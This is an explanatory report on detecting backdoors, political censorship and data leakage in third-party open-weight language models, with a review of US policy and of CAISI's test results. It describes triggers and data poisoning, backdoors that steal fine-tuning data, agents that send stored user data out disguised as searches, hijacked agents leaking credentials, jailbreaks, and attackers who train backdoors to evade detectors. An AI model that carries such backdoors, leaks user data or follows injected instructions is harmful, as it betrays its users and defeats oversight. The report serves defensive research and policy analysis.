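# Using interpretability to detect backdoors, censorship and data leakage in third-party AI models

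## What a third-party model can hide and what an inspector can examine

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. People who use a large language model for everyday work rarely need it, because they can judge the answers by reading them. It becomes important when an organisation runs a third-party model, meaning one that somebody else trained and whose full training record the organisation doesn't have. Staff can test such a model on every prompt they can think of and still not know how it responds to others. Researchers have been trying to find out by examining the model's internals, and policy advisers have begun to press governments to fund the work.

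Many third-party models are now open-weight, so anyone can download their weights and run them on their own machines, usually without seeing the training data. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model computes. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 summary of tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that downloads of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, made by a Beijing company, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

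Organisations that deploy third-party models worry about backdoors, political censorship and data leaks. A test that works well for one can be useless for another, so it helps to define each term precisely.

### Backdoors and the trouble with guessing triggers

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes a backdoored model as one that draws its answer to an input x from a target distribution p_t(y|x) if x contains the trigger T, and from its ordinary distribution p_b(y|x) if it does not. The backdoor is hard to detect because the model behaves like a normal one on any test that does not contain T.

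The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a date, a language or a situation. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models to test detectors. Their triggers included the single token "pls", the statement that the year is 2027, various ways of referring to Joe Biden, a prompt written in Gen-Z slang, and a conversation about a certain famous person. When the trigger appeared, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, labelled dangerous prompts as safe, or became hostile in tone. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists earlier work in which the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model, or a set of short strings scattered over a conversation. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that activates only when several trigger words all appear in different parts of the prompt, which makes accidental discovery much less likely.

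Someone other than the developer may be responsible for a model's hidden behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the whole training process and uploads the resulting model to a public repository, an attacker who plants documents on the web for someone else's model to learn from, and a user who carelessly lets in poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report a real case of planted documents in which a researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put text into public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and the text later let users get past the model's safety training.

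Testing every possible trigger would take too long, even for short triggers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, there are 150,000³, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. A machine that tested a million per second would need roughly 107 years to try them all, and about 16 million years for four-token triggers. Even that speed is optimistic, because each test requires running the model, and Hughes and colleagues ran every candidate on about 150 prompts before scoring it.

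The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the trigger is an arbitrary string and works only when matched exactly. Real triggers may be much easier to find. An attacker targeting a particular ministry has a reason to choose words that the ministry uses, and an inspector can try to guess those. Some triggers are also short enough to find by testing a list of candidates. When Hughes and colleagues ranked about 24,000 single tokens by how often each one produced the unwanted behaviour, the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, they had put the planted trigger on the list themselves, and a defender's list might not include it.

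Backdoors also tend to respond to approximate versions of their triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models random fragments of a five-token trigger. In a very small Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters responded often to three or more tokens, while a Phi model responded less readily to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted one could produce the harmful response. In ToxScreen, a backdoor that the researchers had attached to Joe Biden's name also fired on Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's, up to 97% of the time. An inspector can therefore hope to set off a backdoor with an input close to the trigger, which is much easier to find than the exact trigger.

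By contrast, the calculation does not cover triggers that depend on a prompt's style or topic, because they are not on any list of strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates how sparse such triggers are with a backdoor that responded to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times to see whether it would reveal the backdoor. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it.

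The calculation also assumes that the inspector would recognise a hit. Hughes and colleagues assumed a defender who already knows which behaviour to look for. On one of their models, 97% of random tokens produced that behaviour, so finding the real trigger at the top of the list was uninformative.

### Political censorship

Political censorship in a model is trained refusal, deflection, omission or false statement on topics that a government treats as sensitive. The main difference from a backdoor is that censorship shows often, because it serves no purpose unless it affects ordinary users' everyday questions. A backdoor shows rarely, and its maker wants it to stay hidden. Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model because an evaluator can bring it out by asking about sensitive subjects repeatedly. They add that judging the answers is harder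 than getting them, since people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

Censorship is easy to elicit only if the evaluator asks in the right way. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it found the model highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A buyer who tested only in English would have concluded that the model was relatively uncensored. Chinese formally counts as a trigger under the two-branch rule, but it is still practical to treat censorship and backdoors separately, because an evaluator can think of testing a Chinese model in Chinese without searching 10¹⁵ strings.

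Some cases fall between ordinary bias and a backdoor. The stealthiest attack in ToxScreen made a model produce negative statements about one named person whenever that person came up, with no special word in the prompt. This behavior is as well hidden as any backdoor until someone thinks to ask about that person, and then it looks like ordinary bias.

Interpretability can examine censorship in a model's weights, but not a separate filter that a hosting company runs on its own server. A user who downloads the weights doesn't get that filter. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models locally, so the censorship it measured appears to be in the weights.

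### Four kinds of data leak

"Data leakage" covers at least four different things, and the term causes a good deal of confusion in public debate about foreign models.

The first thing a model can hide is memorised training data. Language models retain parts of their training text, and the right prompt can make them reproduce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this widely documented, and mention researchers who in 2023 got early versions of ChatGPT to reproduce long passages. If a developer trained a model on private records, some of them may be recoverable from the weights, even if no one intended this.

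A model's provider can deliberately steal the data a customer uses for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, often a company's own. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that the provider of an open-weight model can prepare it before release so that it later reveals this data. This is a kind of backdoor, but the data it leaks isn't in the model until the customer fine-tunes it. The provider then only needs to be able to send prompts to the finished model. In the practical setting, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of the queries in a 5,000-example dataset word for word, and up to 94.9% when they knew how the queries began.

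An agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as web search or a store of past conversations, can also send data out through those tools. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained models that, on certain ordinary-looking topics, look up stored information about the user and send it to an outside server, disguised as a search. An agent can also leak data without a backdoor. In what CAISI calls agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. In CAISI's simulated tests of DeepSeek models, hijacked agents sent out users' login credentials. An inspector who sees data leaving therefore has to work out whether the cause is in the weights or in something the agent read.

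Finally, a hosted app can pass what users type to its operator or to the operator's partners. South Korea's privacy regulator found this in DeepSeek's app. ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent* reports an official of the regulator saying that the company had sent users' prompts to a firm called Volcano Engine. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the transferred prompts and appoint a representative in the country. Inspecting the weights could not reveal such a transfer, because they would be the same whether the operator kept every prompt or deleted them all. An organisation can avoid this problem by running the downloaded model on its own hardware, though it may still have the other three.

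### What there is to look at, and who can look

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token in the prompt, the model holds a long list of numbers called activations, often several thousand, and each layer uses its weights to compute a new list from the old one. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the activations change. Neither are labelled. If a model has a rule to write insecure code when it sees a certain date, that rule isn't written out anywhere in the model, and its effect may be spread over millions of weights.

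Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, but this takes a lot of computing power. Many developers instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. This helps an inspector who trusts the original model, because everything the fine-tuning added is in one small file.

How much of this an inspector can reach depends on the arrangement with the supplier.

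| What the inspector has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| An API only | Sending prompts and reading answers, under settings that the operator chooses |
| Downloaded weights | Private testing without limit, recording activations, changing them in mid-run, reading the weights directly, fine-tuning a copy |
| Weights and a reference model | The same, plus comparing the suspect with a copy or ancestor that the inspector trusts to be clean |
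| Weights and the training data | Everything that the weights alone allow, plus searching the data for planted examples |

Customers are often near the top of this table. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses a business that deploys a third-party model as its standard example of "grey-box" access, because the business has the logs and prompts but not the weights or training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "gray-box" for a level of access closer to the model's internals, so the term could mean either in a contract. A user who downloads a Chinese model has the weights and can examine more of it than a customer can of a closed American model. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in which outsiders run their analysis on the supplier's machines without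 copying the weights. Bau directs a service of this kind.

The items in the lower rows are not always as useful as they appear. Hughes and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect a clean reference model, and an ancestor from the same supplier may carry the same backdoor, in which case comparing the two models will not reveal it. Access to the training data may not expose a backdoor either. Banerjee and Aarne cite one experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, and another in which a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked still failed to identify the poisoned examples.

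The weights an inspector examines may not be the ones the public uses. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, in a compressed version that it believed Z.ai also serves. It did not query Z.ai's API, and it warned that results there might differ. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) covers providers who advertise one model and secretly serve a cheaper one, which is hard to detect from outside. An auditor who has the advertised weights can do somewhat better by checking how likely that model was to produce the answers received. But *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also differ in their settings and system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), and that a dishonest one may swap the model for only a small share of requests.

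Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking a file's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of its contents, against a reference. A match would show that the files are identical but not that they are clean, and the check would miss an operator who leaves the weights alone and puts the trigger in the system prompt.

### The main families of method

The simplest way to read a concept from activations is to find a direction for it. Collect one set of prompts where the concept is present, say prompts that the model refuses, and another where it is absent. Record the activations at the same layer for both, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a vector v. For any new prompt with activations h, the score is

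s = v · h

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up. With v = (2, 0, −1) and h = (3, 5, 1), the score is 6 + 0 − 1 = 5. A high score suggests that the concept is active. Hughes and colleagues measure refusal in this way, after scaling the vector to length one. A probe is a close relative: a small classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number.

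Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, reports values above 0.99 for probes on models with deliberately planted backdoors, even when the examples used to build the probe contained no hint of the trigger. These scores are impressive, but they come from activations that arise when the backdoor is about to act, so someone has to supply the trigger first. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to such methods for this reason. Their objection is strong for an inspection before purchase, but weaker for an alarm that runs while the model is in use, because the attacker then supplies the trigger. An alarm that screens millions of harmless prompts will still have to keep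 its false positives very low.

Unlike the use of directions, a sparse autoencoder does not require someone to name the concept in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will represent something a person can recognise and label. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to small models that switched from English to French or German on a fixed trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next.

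To find out what controls the behavior, an inspector has to change the activations while the model is running and watch the output. In the same experiments, removing certain features suppressed the language switch, and turning some features on produced French or German without the trigger. An intervention is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affects the output.

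Inspectors can analyze a model's weights without prompting it, which helps when the trigger is unknown. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked tokens using a statistic computed from the weights alone, and the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Both models in that test were tiny by current standards, and Khilar also found that an attacker who trains against the statistic can push the trigger off the top of the ranking.

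Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find what one has and the other lacks. With a trustworthy reference model, it greatly narrows the search, because the inspector can ignore whatever the two models share. But most fine-tuning produces many harmless differences, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

The newest family of methods trains one model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions in plain language, such as what the other model is about to do. This is convenient for an inspector who does not know what to look for. However, the answer is the output of a language model, and it can be fluent and wrong. An inspector would want to confirm it by some other means, such as an intervention, before accusing a supplier.

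## What governments and their advisers have asked for

Policymakers have rarely asked anyone to examine the internals of a third-party model. Some of their advisers want governments to pay for interpretability research, mainly because they think it will help the United States stay ahead in AI. Members of the US Congress have concentrated on keeping Chinese models out of government systems. More recently they have also asked for systematic tests of those models, but they have not settled on a method. Their reports and letters are good evidence of what officials want but much weaker evidence of what any model's weights contain.

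### Advisers who want interpretability research

In March 2025 Bau and colleagues offered the US government a paper to use in drafting its AI Action Plan. They argued that whoever learns to interpret AI models will dominate the industry, just as the leading companies in medicine got ahead by understanding genes and chemistry in detail. They also thought that American labs with closed models were repeating the mistake of AOL, which controlled internet access for millions of customers but lost out to companies like Google that made the web's contents easy to use.

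The paper calls for sustained funding for projects such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, the service that Bau directs. It also calls for NIST to set up a working group on standards for interpretability and control, and for the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Energy and Defense to set aside computing power for researchers. It does not mention backdoors or political censorship. Its closest remark is that a model might know "a tricky new way to deceive the user".

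The open release of Chinese models worries Congress, but researchers were glad of it because it let them study the models' internals. Bau and colleagues complained that scientists who wanted to study reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had to use DeepSeek's R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to the internals of its own. They thought this had put Chinese AI in the lead in interpretability research for the first time.

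Bau and colleagues' claim that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach" deserves some caution, partly because several of them run organisations that would benefit if the government agreed. McGrath co-founded Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Sarah Schwettmann, another co-author, co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that audits models for labs and governments. One of their main examples is an impressive result in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and taught them to grandmasters. A buyer with a suspect model has a harder problem, because they need to rule out all the harmful ideas in a network, not just find one useful one.

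*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists policy memo written by a policy fellow, comes closer to the concerns of an organisation that runs someone else's model. It lists several ways a model could fail in military or diplomatic use. The model may reason from outdated facts. Attackers may extract secrets it memorised in training, such as proprietary blueprints. Users may also get past its safety training with clever prompts (jailbreaking). The memo mentions built-in backdoors only at the end of the list, in a sentence that also covers models that scheme.

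The paper then explains how interpretability could help with most of these. Researchers might be able to correct an outdated fact inside a model, make it forget a memorised secret, or work out why jailbreaks succeed. The paper notes that current methods of editing a model, or making it forget, tend to damage its general performance. It makes no similar proposal for dealing with backdoors.

The memo first recommends that the federal government name interpretability a priority in its national AI research plan and fund it, for example through grants, prizes and tax credits. It also recommends that agencies sign agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, so that testers can attack systems intended for high-stakes work and researchers can use interpretability to fix the weaknesses the testers find. When agencies buy AI for such work, the memo says they should prefer interpretable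 systems and count not knowing how a system works internally as part of its cost. The memo does not propose scanning foreign models.

The purchasing rule could favor Chinese models over American ones, which is presumably contrary to the intent of a memo on American leadership. The memo acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult. If an agency ranked them by how much of each model outsiders can examine, a Chinese model with downloadable weights would rank above a closed American one.

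The memo relies on a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in which he compares interpretability to an MRI scan and estimates that reliably understanding models' internals could take 5–10 years, or until 2030–2035. Some experts expected human-level AI as early as 2027, and the memo raises the concern that governments would then have to choose between deploying systems they don't understand and falling behind. An official deciding about a Chinese model now has the same problem on a smaller scale. The memo also takes from Amodei the idea of requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Such a rule might work for American developers, but it would be hard to enforce against a foreign lab whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

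### Bans and procurement rules

Congress first focused on the DeepSeek app and the company behind it. In April 2025 Jay Obernolte, the chairman of a House subcommittee, opened a hearing by warning that DeepSeek gave the Chinese Communist Party "a backdoor to this sensitive information" (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*). He meant the personal data that people type into AI systems, not a behaviour trained into a model. Readers of congressional documents need to check which of the two a speaker means by "backdoor".

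A week later the House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek. The committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, and that it covertly manipulates its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. It also thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully used distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model), and reported that the model appeared to run on advanced Nvidia chips. Only the propaganda finding concerns a behaviour that an inspector could look for in the model's weights.

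PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* reports that the committee recommended wider export controls, better enforcement of them, and preparation for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. According to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*, the committee also suggested banning federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models. None of these remedies involved inspecting the models.

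Several bills also sought to keep DeepSeek out of government. In February 2025, Representatives Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill to ban it from government devices. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices* reports that they cited research finding that DeepSeek could share user data with the state-owned company China Mobile. The No Adversarial AI Act, which lawmakers proposed that June, went further. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reports that the act would ban government use of DeepSeek, create a registry of AI systems from foreign adversaries, and set a procedure for removing systems from the registry. If removal required showing that a system was safe, officials would need some standard of evidence, and interpretability could eventually help provide that evidence. FedScoop also notes that the need for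 research exceptions has complicated the push for a ban. Without them, a ban could prevent government scientists from running the models they are supposed to assess.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) acted before Congress did. On 24 July 2026 its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove those they had. The department made the order public in October. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, the order is based on a 2018 law about the security of the government's supply chain and exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence community.

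Most of the department's reasons concern the hosted service. DeepSeek collects personal information when users open an account and stores data on servers in China, and Chinese law gives the state wide access to that data. DHS also appeared to warn about the weights, saying that "the models themselves may contain malware". International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) shows that the evidence DHS cited was research on vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. An agency can run the weights without installing the app, so flaws in the app provide very little evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

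The order nevertheless covers products that other companies have built with DeepSeek's models, so it seems to apply to an American firm that runs the downloaded weights on its own servers, even if no prompt ever reaches China. Such a broad rule may be justified, because an agency may have no easy way to check how a contractor has set up its software, and the model might have an undiscovered backdoor. But the published arguments about Chinese servers don't include these reasons. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* also points out that some of the department's privacy concerns could apply to American models.

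Until they finish removing the products, agencies are supposed to monitor the traffic entering and leaving their networks, keep better logs and flag unusual activity. These precautions make sense for data leaks, but they would do little against a backdoor that made a model write insecure code or insert a false statement into a briefing, because nothing suspicious would need to cross the network. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), an agency that wants an exception must explain why, for instance because the order would disrupt an essential function, and outline other steps to reduce the risk. Inspecting the weights might count as one of those steps.

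Other governments restricted DeepSeek earlier for similar reasons. PYMNTS reports that by February 2025 Australia, Italy and Taiwan had imposed bans, and France, South Korea, Ireland and Belgium were considering them. South Korea's intelligence service also complained about the app, warning that DeepSeek stored users' chat records and collected their keyboard input patterns, which could help to identify individuals. When Reuters asked about the American order, Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry objected to the "over-generalization of national security", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

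### How Congress came to ask for tests

In April 2026 the House committees on homeland security and on China opened a joint investigation into American companies that build products on Chinese models. They wrote first to Airbnb, which used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and to Anysphere, whose coding model Composer 2 was reportedly built on a model from Moonshot. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) gives the chairmen's reasons. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar worried that Chinese labs were distilling American models and releasing the results without the original safeguards. They cited federal tests in which Chinese models repeated party-approved narratives far more often than American ones, and an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads had grown from 1% in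 late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025.

Moolenaar went further in a statement to the press, saying that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities that put Americans' data and businesses at risk" (Business Standard, *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*). He gave no example there. In June, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a related but more careful claim that the spread of Chinese systems embeds party ideology and security weaknesses in other countries' software "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026). This is easier to defend, because a model can be censored or badly secured without anyone having planted a backdoor.

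By the end of July the chairmen had become more accommodating. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes their letter to the delivery company DoorDash, in which they accepted that Chinese models could be cheap, capable and easy to customise. They asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" and better American alternatives. Such a policy would take into account how a company uses a model as well as where the model came from.

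The committees published their findings on 20 November 2026. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes an inquiry into where the models come from, how their makers trained them and how American companies acquire them. The committees took briefings from all three companies and reviewed their internal evaluation records. They also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot check some of their evidence.

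The report's fifth and last finding bears most directly on interpretability. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner warn that as Chinese models become more capable, their "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If that is right, more of the same evaluations won't be enough, and evaluators will need another method. Reading the models' activations or weights is an obvious candidate.

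Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations, including one to evaluate Chinese models systematically, but her account mentions no method for doing it. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes a proposed national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power and shared evaluation facilities. Those facilities could in principle run interpretability tests as well as behavioural ones, but Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, presents them mainly as a way to help American developers improve their own models.

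Much of the rest, including a group of recommendations headed "Know What Is Running", concerns finding out which models companies already use. Smalley mentions a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. The committees compare Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later had to pay $5 billion to replace. They think models will be harder to remove than a radio on a cell tower, which an engineer can find, because a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without mentioning its origin.

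A bill of materials would also help inspectors. If they know that a coding assistant was built from a particular Moonshot model, they can compare the two and see what the later developer changed. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor that both models share.

The committees also want to extend the DeepSeek ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and federal contract work. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that they would remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. These measures would take effect whatever the evaluations found.

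Some of the report's most concrete evidence concerns other dangers. In their foreword the chairmen describe attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Checking the model for backdoors would not have protected the victims, who did not need to be running it themselves. The committees also drew on a September advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. If true, this is serious for the American companies, but copying a competitor's capabilities is not evidence of a hidden trigger.

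### Whether a test could clear a model

According to an article in War on the Rocks, even the most rigorous security reviews will lag behind new ways of poisoning a model, and nobody can certify that even a moderately sized model is free of backdoors. This would limit what officials could learn from systematic evaluation. The article is mainly about legal liability. It compares platforms that host open-weight models with app stores and cloud providers, which already screen software to some degree. It calls the present situation, in which nobody is responsible for the harm such models might cause, "untenable".

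This seems to contradict Bau and colleagues, who thought that the right tools could uncover anything in a model. Part of the disagreement comes from what people mean by measuring a backdoor. Researchers can plant backdoors in hundreds of models and count how many a detector finds, as Hughes and colleagues did. But an official who wants to buy a particular model needs to know the chance that it has no backdoor, which the detector's score does not provide.

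Suppose the official starts out thinking that there is a 1% chance of a backdoor. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A test that catches 70% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm finds nothing. The chance that the model has a backdoor is now

0.01 × 0.3 / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99) ≈ 0.3%

which is a useful improvement. But if the supplier knew about the test and designed the backdoor so that the test would catch it only 10% of the time, the same clean result lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.9%, and the official has learned almost nothing. This is a realistic worry, as Khilar's experiments with such an attacker showed. The official also has no good way to choose the initial 1%, because nobody knows how often real suppliers plant backdoors.

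War on the Rocks is therefore right, at least for now, that testing cannot provide guarantees, but testing can still be useful. A company might accept a small remaining risk in a chatbot that rebooks holidays, while a defence ministry might refuse the same risk in a system that drafts orders. A clean test result could reasonably influence the company's decision much more than the ministry's. A ban may appeal to officials partly because they don't have to estimate these risks, but it treats harmless and dangerous uses the same way.

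### The case against restriction

American companies use Chinese models because they are good and cheap. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. He also cites data from OpenRouter, which directs requests to different models, showing that 60% of American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The true share may be higher, since OpenRouter's data excludes models that companies run on their own machines.

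Uren agrees with much of the joint report but finds its discussion of specific risks "a bit handwavy". He reads the fifth finding as a claim that there may be security risks that are hard to detect, and replies that this is probably true of any AI system, wherever it was made. An American model could have a backdoor too, but the risks aren't necessarily equal. American authorities can investigate an American developer and take it to court, but they have much less power over a company in Hangzhou or Beijing. The Chinese model's weights are often open to inspection, though.

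Uren is reassured by the precautions companies already take. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files against cryptographic hashes, allows only secure file formats and uses several overlapping guardrails. The secure formats keep out ordinary malicious code, but neither they nor the hashes would reveal a backdoor that the developer trained into the weights. Distrusting the model's outputs is more useful against backdoors, because it can limit the damage even if nobody finds the trigger.

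Uren thinks the larger danger is that Chinese labs win the market because their models are good enough and far cheaper. In his view, attempts to hold them back have not worked as hoped, and existing American open-weight models are not as good. He therefore welcomes the committees' proposal to support American developers. He and the chairmen disagree less than his criticism suggests, because the first group of recommendations in their report is headed "Build the American Alternative". In September 2026 Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

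Political pressure can change what companies do before anyone knows what a model contains. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, citing "geopolitical risk". A test that found no backdoor would not remove that risk, because the company could still lose customers or federal business if Congress adopted the proposed bans.

It may not adopt them soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses that month. Garbarino and Moolenaar, both Republicans, therefore stand to lose their chairmanships in January. The incoming leaders have promised extensive oversight of AI companies but have not agreed on its form. Meanwhile, the DHS order against DeepSeek remains in force, and the department must review it within a year of issuing it.

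## What tests of model outputs have found in Chinese models

Behavioural tests, which examine only a model's outputs, have found strong evidence that Chinese models censor political topics. They have found weaker evidence that some of these models write less secure code in certain political contexts, and no proof of a planted backdoor. These tests are usually cheaper than interpretability and need less expertise, so an inspector has reason to use interpretability only for what a model's outputs can't show.

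### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. For V3.1, TechRepublic puts the rate at 5% of responses in English and 12% in Chinese. These rates are less dramatic than the ratio sounds. Even in Chinese, most of V3.1's answers didn't repeat the narratives CAISI was looking for, though an answer can also avoid repeating a narrative by saying very little.

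When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, it scored each model by the average share of party talking points that its answers agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives Kimi a score of about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek R1-0528's, and 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so the 26% is not comparable with V3.1's 12%.

DeepSeek's security results from September 2025 were worse than its political ones. Agents built on R1-0528, its most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These weaknesses matter to buyers, but they are not evidence of a backdoor, because in both tests the malicious instructions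 came from an outsider.

Resistance to such attacks seems to depend more on the individual model than on its country of origin. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, chose the best one for each task, and never succeeded. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks. Hijacking GLM-5.2 took more attempts than hijacking the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than hijacking the closed American models.

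CAISI published less about censorship in 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May, covers only capability and cost, and concludes that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers capabilities, security and safeguards against misuse. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced in July with CAISI's British counterpart, covers only the model's hacking ability and how readily it helps with hacking. These publications don't show buyers whether any of the three models follows the party line in Chinese.

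None of these publications reports searching for backdoors or examining activations. CAISI had some opportunity to do both with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, because it ran them on its own cloud servers from downloaded weights. It had less opportunity with Kimi K3, because the assessment came out a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

### Whether training data explains the censorship

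A Chinese model might give party-line answers because its developer trained it to, or because it learned from Chinese text that censors had already filtered. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused much more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors.

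Pan and Xu argue that differences in technology and markets cannot fully explain the gap between Chinese and other models. The gap shrank as the questions became less sensitive. If the Chinese models were just less capable, or built for customers with little interest in politics, they should do about as badly on mild political questions as on sensitive ones. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and other models. If Chinese-language training text were the whole cause, the language of the question should matter more.

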